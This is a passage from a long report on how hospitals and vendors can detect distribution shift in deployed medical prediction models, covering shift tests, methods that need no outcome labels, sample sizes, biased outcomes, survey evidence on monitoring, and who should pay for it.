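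The classifier did best. With 500 images from each sample for training and another 500 for testing, it detected every shift in image quality and in other eye diseases. The output tests did equally well on other eye diseases but worse on most of the other shifts. *Failing Loudly* found the reverse ranking, with the classifier doing poorly on small samples. In a separate trial with images too poor to interpret, the classifier detected the shift with 100 training images and about 50 test images from each sample.

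A change to female patients only was far harder to detect, because human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from such an image. Only the classifier managed it, detecting the change 79% of the time after training on 30,000 images. One hospital with 5,000 patients a year would need about six years to collect that many. (All 40 hospitals together would need about two months, but would then detect only a change they shared.)

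Koch and colleagues had both the reference and the "live" images. They assume that the manufacturer, or an auditor, would have both too, and they note that EU device law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring after sale. They acknowledge that the manufacturer needs technical access to live images and has to protect patients' data. The study therefore shows what a developer could detect if hospitals sent it their images. Koch and colleagues add that an external auditor would find the work harder because it requires technical knowledge of the particular product.

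The output tests are the closest to what an operator could run alone, because they need no training on live images. A hospital could run them if it had the model and the developer's reference scores. The tests would probably detect a rise in other eye diseases but miss a change in the sex ratio of patients.

### Subasri and colleagues on hospital records

Subasri and colleagues used patient records from 2010 to 2020 instead of images. They tried several combinations of methods on artificial shifts and chose MMD applied to the outputs of their mortality model. For each real comparison, they trained a model on the reference group, fitted the detector to 10,000 random patients from that group, and tested it on increasing numbers of patients from the other group.

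The detector found shifts in patients who came from nursing homes or other hospitals and in patients under 65, with larger shifts the younger the patients were. It found none between men and women. It also found no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but with a 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Anyone who waits for a large sample may therefore average out a short disruption.

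For hospital type, the result depended on which group was the reference. The test detected a shift when community hospitals were the reference and academic hospitals' patients were compared with them, but not when the groups were swapped. The test used the outputs of a model trained on the reference group, so changing the reference also changed the model. A vendor that trained its model at academic hospitals might therefore find no shift at a community hospital even if its patients differed from those in the training data.

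In this study, too, one team had all the data, because the seven hospitals had contributed their records to GEMINI, a shared research collection. The researchers could therefore use any hospital or period as the reference. A hospital outside such a collection could have repeated the comparisons over time, including the one for COVID-19, but not those between hospitals.

### An experiment that would settle the question

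None of these studies ran the same test with several reference datasets to measure how much worse detection gets without the developer's data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) classifies monitoring methods by whether they need training data after release and treats that need as a barrier to wide use, but this classification does not measure the loss in detection.

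Measuring this would require a commercial model, its developer's held-out cases, and at least a year of live data from several hospitals not involved in training. Koch and colleagues recommend a related step, which is to work with the manufacturer to try their tests on shifts that a deployed product has already encountered. In the study proposed here, researchers would list the differences present on the first day and those that appeared later, then add a few artificial ones, such as a wrong unit or an older group of patients. They would run the same tests with five references: the developer's full cases, their embeddings, the histograms of inputs and scores, the list of averages for approximate MMD, and the hospital's own first month.

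Every version should have the same false-alarm rate, or the one that raises alarms most readily will appear to be the best. For each shift, the researchers would record how often each version detects it and how many live cases that takes. They would need 400 random draws to estimate each detection rate to within about five percentage points. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not reveal its effect on the model, so the researchers would also need outcomes.

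Using the first month of deployment as the baseline should detect later changes about as well as using the developer's data, but it should miss changes present from the start. It is unclear how many of those missed changes the developer's histograms and averages would reveal. If they revealed most of them, developers could send every customer a small file of summaries without sharing patient records. If only the full cases or embeddings worked, someone would have to hold the developer's and operator's data in one place.

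## Can harmful shift be detected without outcomes?

Without outcome data, a hospital can detect some harmful shifts, but no method can detect all of them. Suppose 10% of patients with the same age, symptoms and test results have a disease. A new strain then spreads, and 30% of patients with that record have it. The model still scores them at 10%. If such patients are as common as before, the hospital's inputs and scores look the same, and no test on them can detect that the risk has tripled.

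A more sophisticated test would not detect pure concept shift without outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that anything a monitor computes from the inputs, including the model's scores and its confidence in them, is a function of X, so its distribution stays the same as long as P(X) does. In the paper's trials, pure concept shift changed none of the indirect measures. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a finance paper about models that rank shares, similarly proves that no summary of case-by-case predictions of a model's errors can detect pure concept shift better than guessing.

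Attackers can exploit this limit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks in which the pattern of fraud changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so any monitor that has only the inputs cannot detect the change.

Concept shift rarely occurs without a change in the inputs. When COVID-19 arrived, a test on the inputs could have detected the change in patients, but it would not have measured the harm done by the concept shift.

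### What extra assumptions make possible

An analyst who estimates performance without outcomes has to assume something about how the data have changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, an analyst can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy only if those assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the new data.

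Covariate shift and label shift both meet that condition, but they lead to different answers from the same data. Take the hospital whose log showed 850 flags a year instead of 675, and treat the flag as the only thing anyone knows about a patient. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient is as likely to be sick as before (about 30%), and so is an unflagged one (about 1.2%). Under label shift, the model still flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the share of sick patients must have changed. If r is the share of patients flagged, a is the sensitivity and b is the false-alarm rate, the new share of sick patients is

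q = (r − b) / (a − b) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The table compares the two with a fault that only raises the false-alarm rate. All three produce 850 flags among 5,000 patients.

| Explanation | Sick patients | Correct flags | False flags | Missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 400 | 450 | 100 |
| Covariate shift | 300 | 252 | 598 | 48 |
| Fault that raises false alarms | 250 | 200 | 650 | 50 |

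The formula for q is the simplest form of label-shift correction. With several diseases, a confusion matrix replaces a and b. It lists the model's average scores for patients with each true diagnosis. If the matrix is invertible, an analyst can recover how common each disease has become, and *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives a condition under which it is. Inversion fails if, for example, patients with two different diseases get the same average scores.

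The developer can supply the matrix from its test results and the operator can supply the live scores, so neither needs new outcomes. But the correction cannot detect when its assumption is false. If a fault caused the extra flags, the formula would still give an estimate of 500 sick patients when there were 250.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, average thresholded confidence. The developer starts with held-out cases whose outcomes it knows. If the model is right on 90% of them, the developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of them, say 0.7. The operator then checks on what share of live cases the model's confidence exceeds 0.7. If the share is 84%, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

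In tests on image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The shifts included corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups. The right threshold for the old data is not necessarily right for the new, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts. It would fail on the patients whose risk rose from 10% to 30%, because the model's confidence in their scores would not change.

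The method would be easy to share, since the developer only has to send one number. It is weaker in medicine because it estimates overall accuracy. When 5% of patients have a disease, a model that flags nobody is right 95% of the time, so a hospital could get a high accuracy estimate even if the model missed many sick patients.

### D3M and disagreement between models

Another approach is to check whether models that fit the training data equally well also agree on live cases. They usually agree on the kinds of patients that the training data cover well but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, in which case at least some of the models must be wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this idea in a three-stage monitoring method called D3M.

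The developer first trains a neural network with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. The network can then generate many alternative predictions without retraining, and its main prediction comes from their average.

To calibrate the monitor, the developer draws m held-out cases and generates K alternative sets of predictions for them (5,000 in the experiments). It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions:

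φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Here ȳᵢ is the main prediction for case i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in set k, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much disagreement is normal.

After launch, the operator computes the disagreement rate φ for m live cases and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the stored values. For example, if 95% of the stored values for normal disagreement are below 12%, a rate of 19% on 200 recent patients raises an alarm. The operator can do this without outcomes or training data.

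The proof behind D3M assumes that there is no concept shift. It also applies to an idealised version that searches all well-fitting models for the one that disagrees most, whereas the practical version only samples some. Under those conditions, the false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level only by an amount that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. More live cases improve detection only if the shift raises the greatest possible disagreement above its level on familiar cases. Otherwise, D3M detects the shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

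The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets in which a shift was known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm when its permitted false-alarm rate was 10%.

| Live cases in each batch | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
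| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the settings that detected each shift best, and counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A hospital could check the false-alarm rate the same way, but it could not tune the monitor to a shift that had not happened yet. Results with small batches also varied a lot from run to run.

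The team then tested D3M on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. When they trained the model on earlier patients and tested it on each half-year up to the end of 2021, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Performance dropped and D3M detected it, but so did all the rival methods, so D3M's advantage was that it raised few alarms when the shift was harmless.

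D3M therefore needs the developer before launch and the operator afterwards. A hospital cannot easily add it to a finished commercial model, because someone has to build the Bayesian layer into the network. Once the developer has built it in, the hospital can run the monitor on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone.

### WATCH and weighted conformal martingales

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, can detect concept shift, but only because its main test uses outcomes. For each new case, it measures how far the model's prediction was from the actual outcome. It then computes a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration cases with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

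WATCH combines these p-values through imaginary bets that something has changed. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. A surprising error with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and an unsurprising one with p = 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake is not expected to grow or shrink (mathematicians call this a martingale). But 14 cases in a row with p = 0.1 would multiply the stake more than a hundredfold.

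If nothing has changed, the probability that the stake ever grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c. A hospital that waits for a hundredfold increase before raising an alarm therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every patient for years. With an ordinary test repeated every month, the chance of a false alarm keeps growing.

An unweighted version would also raise an alarm at harmless changes in the patient mix. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When this martingale passes a set level, WATCH starts estimating how much more or less common each kind of patient has become and weights the calibration cases to match. If patients over 75 go from 20% of the total to 60%, each calibration patient over 75 counts three times as much as before and each younger one half as much. Errors typical of older patients then no longer look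 unusual.

Comparing the two martingales can suggest the cause of a shift. If only the input martingale grows, the patients have changed in a way that the weights can correct for. If both grow, the change is too extreme for the weights to correct, perhaps because many patients are older than any in the calibration set. If only the main martingale grows, the likely cause is concept shift, as with the patients whose risk rose from 10% to 30%.

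However, a shift that WATCH treats as mild can still do harm. At the hospital whose patients became older, the risk at each age stayed the same, so with accurate weights WATCH would probably raise no alarm. It would adjust its prediction ranges so that they still contained the true value as often as intended, but a hospital that acts only on flags would miss 25 more patients a year. Such a hospital also has to count missed patients directly.

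In experiments with artificial concept shifts and a 1% limit on false alarms, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 cases on data from a US survey of medical spending, while a method that tracked errors more directly took 537. WATCH took 190 cases to the other method's 603 on bicycle hire data, and 173 to its 803 on superconductor data. The advantage mostly shrank when the researchers allowed a false alarm about once in 20,000 cases. WATCH then took 102 cases on the medical survey, compared with 111 for the other method, and was no faster on bicycle hire. Unweighted martingales were as quick as WATCH in all these tests, but they also raised alarms at a mild shift in the survey data, which WATCH did not.

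The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the weights are accurate and a new case does not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition after finding a gap in their original proof. They have not yet tried WATCH in a working hospital. A disease that affects 5% of patients would probably take longer to monitor than medical spending, because most patients would provide little information about the model's sensitivity.

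An operator could run WATCH without the training data or access to the model's inner workings. The method needs the predictions, the outcomes and a calibration set, which could come from a period in silent mode. A developer could run it only if hospitals sent their outcomes. Either party could start the inputs-only martingale immediately if it had the live inputs.

### Drift alarms without measured harm

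Kore and colleagues compared drift detection with performance monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays taken in the Ontario hospital system between 2016 and 2020. Their drift test raised delayed alarms at the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, but the model's average AUC for 14 findings barely changed. They concluded that performance is a poor indicator of data drift.

A hospital mainly wants to know whether drift has harmed performance, and the study is harder to interpret on that question. The stable AUC may mean that the model still worked well. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a model that still recognised fluid and enlarged hearts would score well even if it handled the new disease badly. Averaging across findings may also have hidden some harm. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average measures moved by less than 3%, while the scores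 for individual findings were more sensitive. Software had also extracted the "true" findings from radiologists' reports, and a change in how radiologists wrote could have affected its accuracy.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels, which seems the best use of them. Alarms can also show that an existing check no longer matches the patient population. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patients. The review finds about 91% accuracy. If the patient proportions reverse and the hospital keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women, it will still find about 91%, although the model's accuracy across all patients has dropped to about 81%.

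A more controlled experiment confirms that a monitor can detect a real change that does no harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the embeddings inside two public chest X-ray models, but only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A test on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six trials, and a test on the outputs raised none.

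They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The embedding test detected 97% of these changes and the output test detected 52%. They estimated the harm with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The change in the model's average probability predicted this harm best, with less than half the error of a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. But it predicted losses of AUC less accurately than a guess of that kind, and the embedding test predicted those losses best.

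So a hospital has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before choosing a monitor. Turning a signal into an estimate of harm also takes labelled examples of earlier shifts. A developer could make these by altering its own test images, although a blurred image may be a poor stand-in for a new scanner. (Both models were weaker than the researchers had planned, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better ones also showed that a detectable change can be harmless.)

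### What it costs to measure performance directly

Dolin and colleagues propose running their two tests in sequence, starting with the one for data shift. If it detects a shift, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen too far or is below a fixed minimum, then looks for the patients most affected. This sequence reduces the number of labels needed, but its test for concept shift also requires outcomes. A hospital that measured performance only when an input test detected a shift would never measure it after a pure concept shift, so hospitals also need some performance checks on a fixed schedule.

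To detect a fall in sensitivity from a known baseline p₀ to p₁, the number of diseased patients needed is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

As before, 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.70, n is about 137. If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs 2,740 cases to find 137 patients with it, which would take each of the 40 hospitals between six and seven months.

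That is the minimum, and it assumes the hospital already has a reliable baseline. If the hospital has to estimate one from an earlier period, it needs about 293 diseased patients in each period, which is more than a year of cases before the change and more than a year after it. A good baseline figure from the developer would save much of this work, but only if it applied to that hospital's patients and used the same definition of disease.

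Allowing a tolerance also increases the number of patients needed. Suppose the hospital accepts a fall of five percentage points and wants to show that the true fall, which is ten, exceeds this. Even a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, then needs about 480 diseased patients, or nearly two years of cases. Small hospitals will often have to choose between a quick alarm with more false positives and a firm conclusion that comes very late.

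### Late outcomes

Waiting for outcomes adds to these times. If each diagnosis takes six months to confirm, the hospital needs more than a year to detect the fall to 70%, and the model misses about 26 additional patients in the meantime. Early outcomes can also mislead. A bank learns about borrowers who default in the first month long before it learns about the rest, so it should compare this year's loans at six months with last year's at six months.

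One remedy is to monitor a surrogate, an earlier or more easily obtained sign of the outcome. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days rather than 90. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* also uses early, partial outcomes to get around its own impossibility result. But the relation between a surrogate and the true outcome can shift too. When American hospitals changed to a new set of diagnostic codes, a monitor that used the codes as outcomes could have raised an alarm about a model whose performance had not declined.

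### Patients who are never tested

Doctors often test the patients a model flags and few of the others. Suppose a hospital tests everyone flagged and finds 200 sick patients. The model missed another 50, but only 20 of them ever get a diagnosis there. The model's sensitivity appears to be 200/220, or 91%, but is really 80%. If the true figure then falls to 70% and the hospital still diagnoses 40% of the missed patients, the sensitivity appears to be 175/205, or 85%, so the records show only about half of the fall. If the hospital never tested an unflagged patient, the sensitivity would always appear to be 100%. Banks have a similar problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

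The hospital can correct this by testing a random sample of unflagged patients. There are 4,325 of them a year, and testing one in ten would find about five who are sick, which implies that the model missed about 50. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily make the count three or seven instead of five. Testing a larger share of the patients who score just below the threshold is more efficient, as long as the results are weighted to account for each patient's chance of selection. Dolin and colleagues recommend active labelling, a more elaborate version in which an algorithm chooses the most informative cases. They cite methods for choosing cases this way that keep two-sample tests valid.

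### Alarms that change the outcome

Preventive care can distort the records in a different way, by making correct flags look like mistakes, as with the readmission model. For example, a model might predict a complication that 250 patients a year would have without extra care. If it flags 200 of them and treatment prevents half of those complications, the records show 100 complications among flagged patients and 50 among the rest, so sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%. If treatment improves and prevents three-quarters, the apparent figure drops to 50%. If staff begin to ignore the alerts, it rises to 80%. A monitor that uses these records would therefore raise an alarm when care improved and show a recovery when care got worse.

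A period in silent mode avoids this problem, but only until the alerts begin. The hospital could later withhold a random 10% of alerts and compare the outcomes. In this example, about 20 patients who needed an alert would not get one, and ten of them would have a complication that treatment could have prevented. Withholding alerts might be acceptable when they prompt a follow-up telephone call, but hardly when they warn of sepsis.

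The records can also be adjusted for the treatment each patient received. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* cites work by Feng and colleagues that treats monitoring as a causal inference problem, but notes that the true causal relationships are not available. The adjustment works only if the hospital recorded why staff treated some patients and not others. Where possible, it is simpler to use an outcome that the alert cannot affect, such as a blood culture taken before the alert.

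### Who can obtain usable outcomes

| Outcome | Who can obtain it | Typical delay | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | Hospital; a registry or developer if the hospital shares it | Hours or days | The radiologist may have seen the AI result |
| Diagnosis from a review of records | Hospital | Weeks | Doctors test flagged patients more often |
| Death or readmission within 30 days | Hospital, with gaps; insurers or national records for other sites | A month or more | Alerts lead to treatment |
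| Cancer found after a negative screen | Screening service, with help from cancer registries | Up to three years | Some patients move away |
| Loan default | Bank | Months or years | No outcome for rejected applicants |

The operator is usually the only party that can obtain these outcomes in a usable form. It can test some of the unflagged patients, record who received treatment after an alert, and keep the definition of disease the same from year to year. A developer that received only a file of diagnoses could not tell whether a patient with no diagnosis was healthy or untested. Even the hospital does not learn what happened to patients the system missed if they seek help elsewhere, so it sometimes needs records from insurers or national registries.

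The developer can provide a baseline for sensitivity, a confusion matrix, a confidence threshold, or the stored disagreement values for D3M. With these, a hospital can run inexpensive checks every week and use some of its record reviews to follow up alarms. The remaining reviews should go to randomly chosen patients, because only those reviews could reveal that patients with a score of 10% now have a 30% risk.

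## Do operators and developers monitor in practice?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report checking at least some of them after launch, but national surveys do not show how often they check or what they do about a bad result. Less is publicly known about developers' monitoring, so researchers have had to rely on approval documents and fault reports.

### What hospitals report

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology, which 2,253 hospitals answered in 2024, a response rate of 51%. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records that year. The table shows what share of those users had evaluated their models on data from their own hospital or health system.

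| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias, such as more false alarms in one racial group | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals appear to have answered "none", but many more did not know.

A hospital could answer yes whether it tested its models every week or had tested them only once, a month after launch. It could also answer yes if its parent company had tested the models at another site, because the question covered data from the whole health system. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may have wanted the hospital to look careful.

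Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 53% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 65% of those with 400 or more. The gap between health system members (62%) and independent hospitals (38%) was twice as large, possibly because one central team can serve every hospital in a system. For-profit hospitals reported the most monitoring, at 81%, but only 222 of them answered, and a few large chains could account for much of that figure.

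Hospitals that build their own models are also more likely to test them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, who used the 2023 survey. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in health systems did more checking. Nong's team suggests that building a model and testing one require similar skills. If so, hospitals that depend entirely on vendors' models are the least able to check them.

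A hospital with those skills can test a vendor's model and build its own, as Stanford did. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* reports an AUC of 0.73 for a vendor's model that predicts death within a year, whereas the vendor had reported 0.86 for cancer patients. Stanford's own model reached 0.82. However, the Stanford patients all had metastatic cancer, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.86 may partly reflect a narrower group of patients.

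### Where the figure of 58.1% comes from

In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI governance in hospitals, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) state that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024, and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. The percentage comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* by Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who analysed the same hospital association survey as Chang and colleagues.

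The figure covers only hospitals that use such models, and it matches the 58% in the table, which is the share that evaluated all or most of them. Adding the hospitals that evaluated some or few brings the total to 79%. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the other 42% do no monitoring. The statement about drift detection may be true, but the survey did not ask about it. (The review also calls 47.4% of hospitals a majority.)

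Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. This could hinder monitoring, because a hospital that does not know who built a model cannot ask the developer for a reference sample or a list of failure modes.

### What developers disclose

The usual figure for developers is that about 9% of FDA-approved AI tools have a plan for surveillance after launch. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, credits this figure to Dolin and colleagues, but it appears to come from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). For that paper, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 (9.0%)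 "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance".

That is a count of documents, and a company may monitor its device without saying so in the summary the FDA publishes when it authorises the device. The summaries also leave out many things the companies certainly knew. For example, 435 of the 692 included no sample size. The count could also be too high, since a company may describe a study and never finish it.

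Better evidence would have to come from the companies. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a study of a tool for assessing skin lesions, reports "limited transparency" about how manufacturers carry out surveillance and recommends that they publish their results. Companies may do more monitoring than the few published studies suggest, since El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports for their review. The FDA has since said, in draft guidance from 2025, that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on regulating health care AI.

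Recalls suggest that companies find some faults without waiting for reports of harm. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to July 2023, of which 5.2% had adverse-event reports and 5.8% had been recalled. At least a few devices must therefore have been recalled without such a report. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI, either because AI devices cause fewer problems or because people notice fewer of the problems they cause.

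### What adverse-event reports cannot record

The study of adverse-event reports that Price cites supports the second explanation. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems. Two products accounted for 594 of them (63%): a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth. Price repeats the paper's claim that a handful of devices account for 98% of the reports, but the paper's table does not support that figure. The four device types with the most reports account for 776 of them (82%).

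Many reports lack the details needed to investigate a shift. All 943 omit where the event happened, and 32% omit the date. Without a place and a date, an investigator cannot check whether a hospital had just changed its scanner or laboratory software.

A single report also cannot show whether a model's probabilities are right. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, but the patient is healthy. This is not a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the model gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are wrong.

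The three categories (malfunction, injury and death) also leave no place to record covariate shift or concept shift. They do not identify deaths reliably, since in both reports classed as deaths, the caller had indicated that the device was not responsible. Doctors who find a tool useless and start to ignore it will probably not report anything.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on important changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. These reports would create a record of known shifts, but Babic and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change without the manufacturer knowing.

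### Why each party may do too little

Vendors have an incentive not to look for faults. A vendor that finds one might have to recall the product, pay injured patients and lose customers to a competitor that looked less carefully. If it does not look, the fault may never come to light. Public reports can make this incentive worse. Babic and colleagues note that the products with the most reports may have the most diligent makers, so a buyer who compared the totals could punish the more careful company.

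Vendors also have reasons to monitor their models. A fault is usually cheaper to fix, and less embarrassing, if the vendor finds it early than if a customer publishes it, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. This incentive is strongest where customers can run such tests, and most hospitals are less able to do so than Michigan.

When a hospital pays for monitoring, most of the benefit may go to other hospitals. Suppose a thorough test costs $50,000 and would expose a fault that wastes $5,000 a year at each of the 40 hospitals. Fixing the fault would save them $200,000 a year, but the hospital that paid for the test would save only $5,000. Each hospital would do better to wait for another to pay, so the test may never happen, even though it would cost each of them only $1,250 if they split it equally.

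Hospitals have a stronger incentive to look for local faults than for faults in the model itself. A hospital that finds an error in its own glucose conversion, for example, gets the whole benefit. Hospitals therefore probably look harder for local faults, although the surveys do not separate the two kinds.

### Lenders and house buyers

Banks have a stronger motive to monitor, because a bad credit model loses them their own money. US bank regulators told them in 2011 guidance to monitor the models they buy as well as those they build, using the bank's own outcomes. Some banks may not have followed that guidance.

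Chang and colleagues compare hospitals with financial firms, which have three lines of defence, each with a different job: front-line operations, risk managers and internal auditors. In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive models, and a quarter of hospitals named four groups. But the hospital survey did not ask whether the groups divided the work, so some may have assumed that another was doing it.

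An organization with a strong motive and good data can still fail to detect shift early. The property company Zillow used its own forecasts to buy and resell houses, so it was both developer and operator, and it learned the true prices within months. It still bought many houses for more than it could expect to sell them for. In November 2021 it announced that it would close its house-buying business, after writing down its houses by about $300 million in one quarter. Shift was probably not the only cause, since Zillow was also trying to buy houses faster.

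### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued, roughly, that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now known as the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

For monitoring, the answer depends on the task. The table uses invented but plausible costs for the vendor and its 40 hospitals.

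| Task | Vendor does it for all 40 | Each hospital does it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a check for impossible values, such as a glucose of 5 mg/dL | $40,000 once | 40 × $5,000 = $200,000 |
| Compare results across hospitals to find a common fault | $60,000 a year | 40 × $60,000 = $2,400,000 a year |
| Confirm diagnoses in 200 patient records | 40 × $18,000 = $720,000 a year | 40 × $10,000 = $400,000 a year |
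| Record when a laboratory changes its equipment | 40 × $500 = $20,000 a year | 40 × $50 = $2,000 a year |

The vendor is cheaper when one piece of work serves every customer. Hospitals are cheaper when the work requires local records or local knowledge, because an outsider also has to negotiate access and learn each hospital's codes. The American Hospital Association's request that vendors take on monitoring therefore makes economic sense for the first two tasks, but not for the last two. (A registry might do the comparison for about the same price as the vendor.)

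Costs also depend on whether a hospital has its own analysts. A health system that does might review 200 records for $10,000, while an independent hospital that had to hire a consultant might pay $30,000. For the independent hospital, the vendor could be cheaper even for reviewing records.

Avoiding harm requires fixing the problem as well as detecting it, and different parties may have to do each. A hospital might easily find that a model misses too many patients over 90, but only the vendor can retrain it. If the hospital bore the whole loss from these errors, the vendor would have little reason to act on the finding.

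Liability also works poorly when nobody can tell what caused a particular harm. At the hospital whose patients became older, the model missed 75 sick patients a year instead of 50. Each of the 75 misses has only a one in three chance of being due to the shift, so a court that requires the cause to be more likely than not could reject every claim. A contract that requires regular accuracy figures would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to prove what harmed a particular patient.

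Hospital executives are also discussing vendors' accountability once a tool is in use. *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026) presents the views of two chief medical information officers on this, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. If a model needs continuing care, as the headline suggests, a one-off sale is the wrong kind of contract.

### Epic's validation software

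Epic has divided the work roughly as in the table. In 2024 it released seismometer, free, open-source software for testing predictive models. A hospital supplies a model's past scores and the patients' outcomes, and the software calculates how accurate the model was overall and for different groups of patients. The hospital can repeat the analysis later to look for a decline, and can also test models from other developers. Epic had to write the code only once, and patients' records can stay at the hospital.

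The package removes only part of the work. The hospital still needs someone who can run the software, extract the outcomes and decide what counts as a case of sepsis. The package cannot correct a bad definition, and a hospital that used billing codes as outcomes could repeat the weakness in Epic's original analysis. But because the code is public, outsiders can check how the package calculates each figure, which they could not do if Epic sent customers only a finished report.

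The surveys offer a hint that vendor support may help. Chang and colleagues give separate figures for customers of the market-leading supplier of electronic records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) identify that supplier as Epic in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Epic's customers that checked the accuracy of all or most models rose from 69% to 80%, while the share among other suppliers' customers went from 53% to 52%. The share that checked all or most models for bias rose from 45% to 64% among Epic's customers and from 42% to 45% among the rest.

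The new software probably explains little of this, because the 2024 survey ran from April to September and many hospitals would not have had time to adopt it. Epic's customers may also be richer or more likely to belong to a large system. Later surveys could give a better answer if hospitals reported which software they use and when they last ran a test.

### Money, skill or motive

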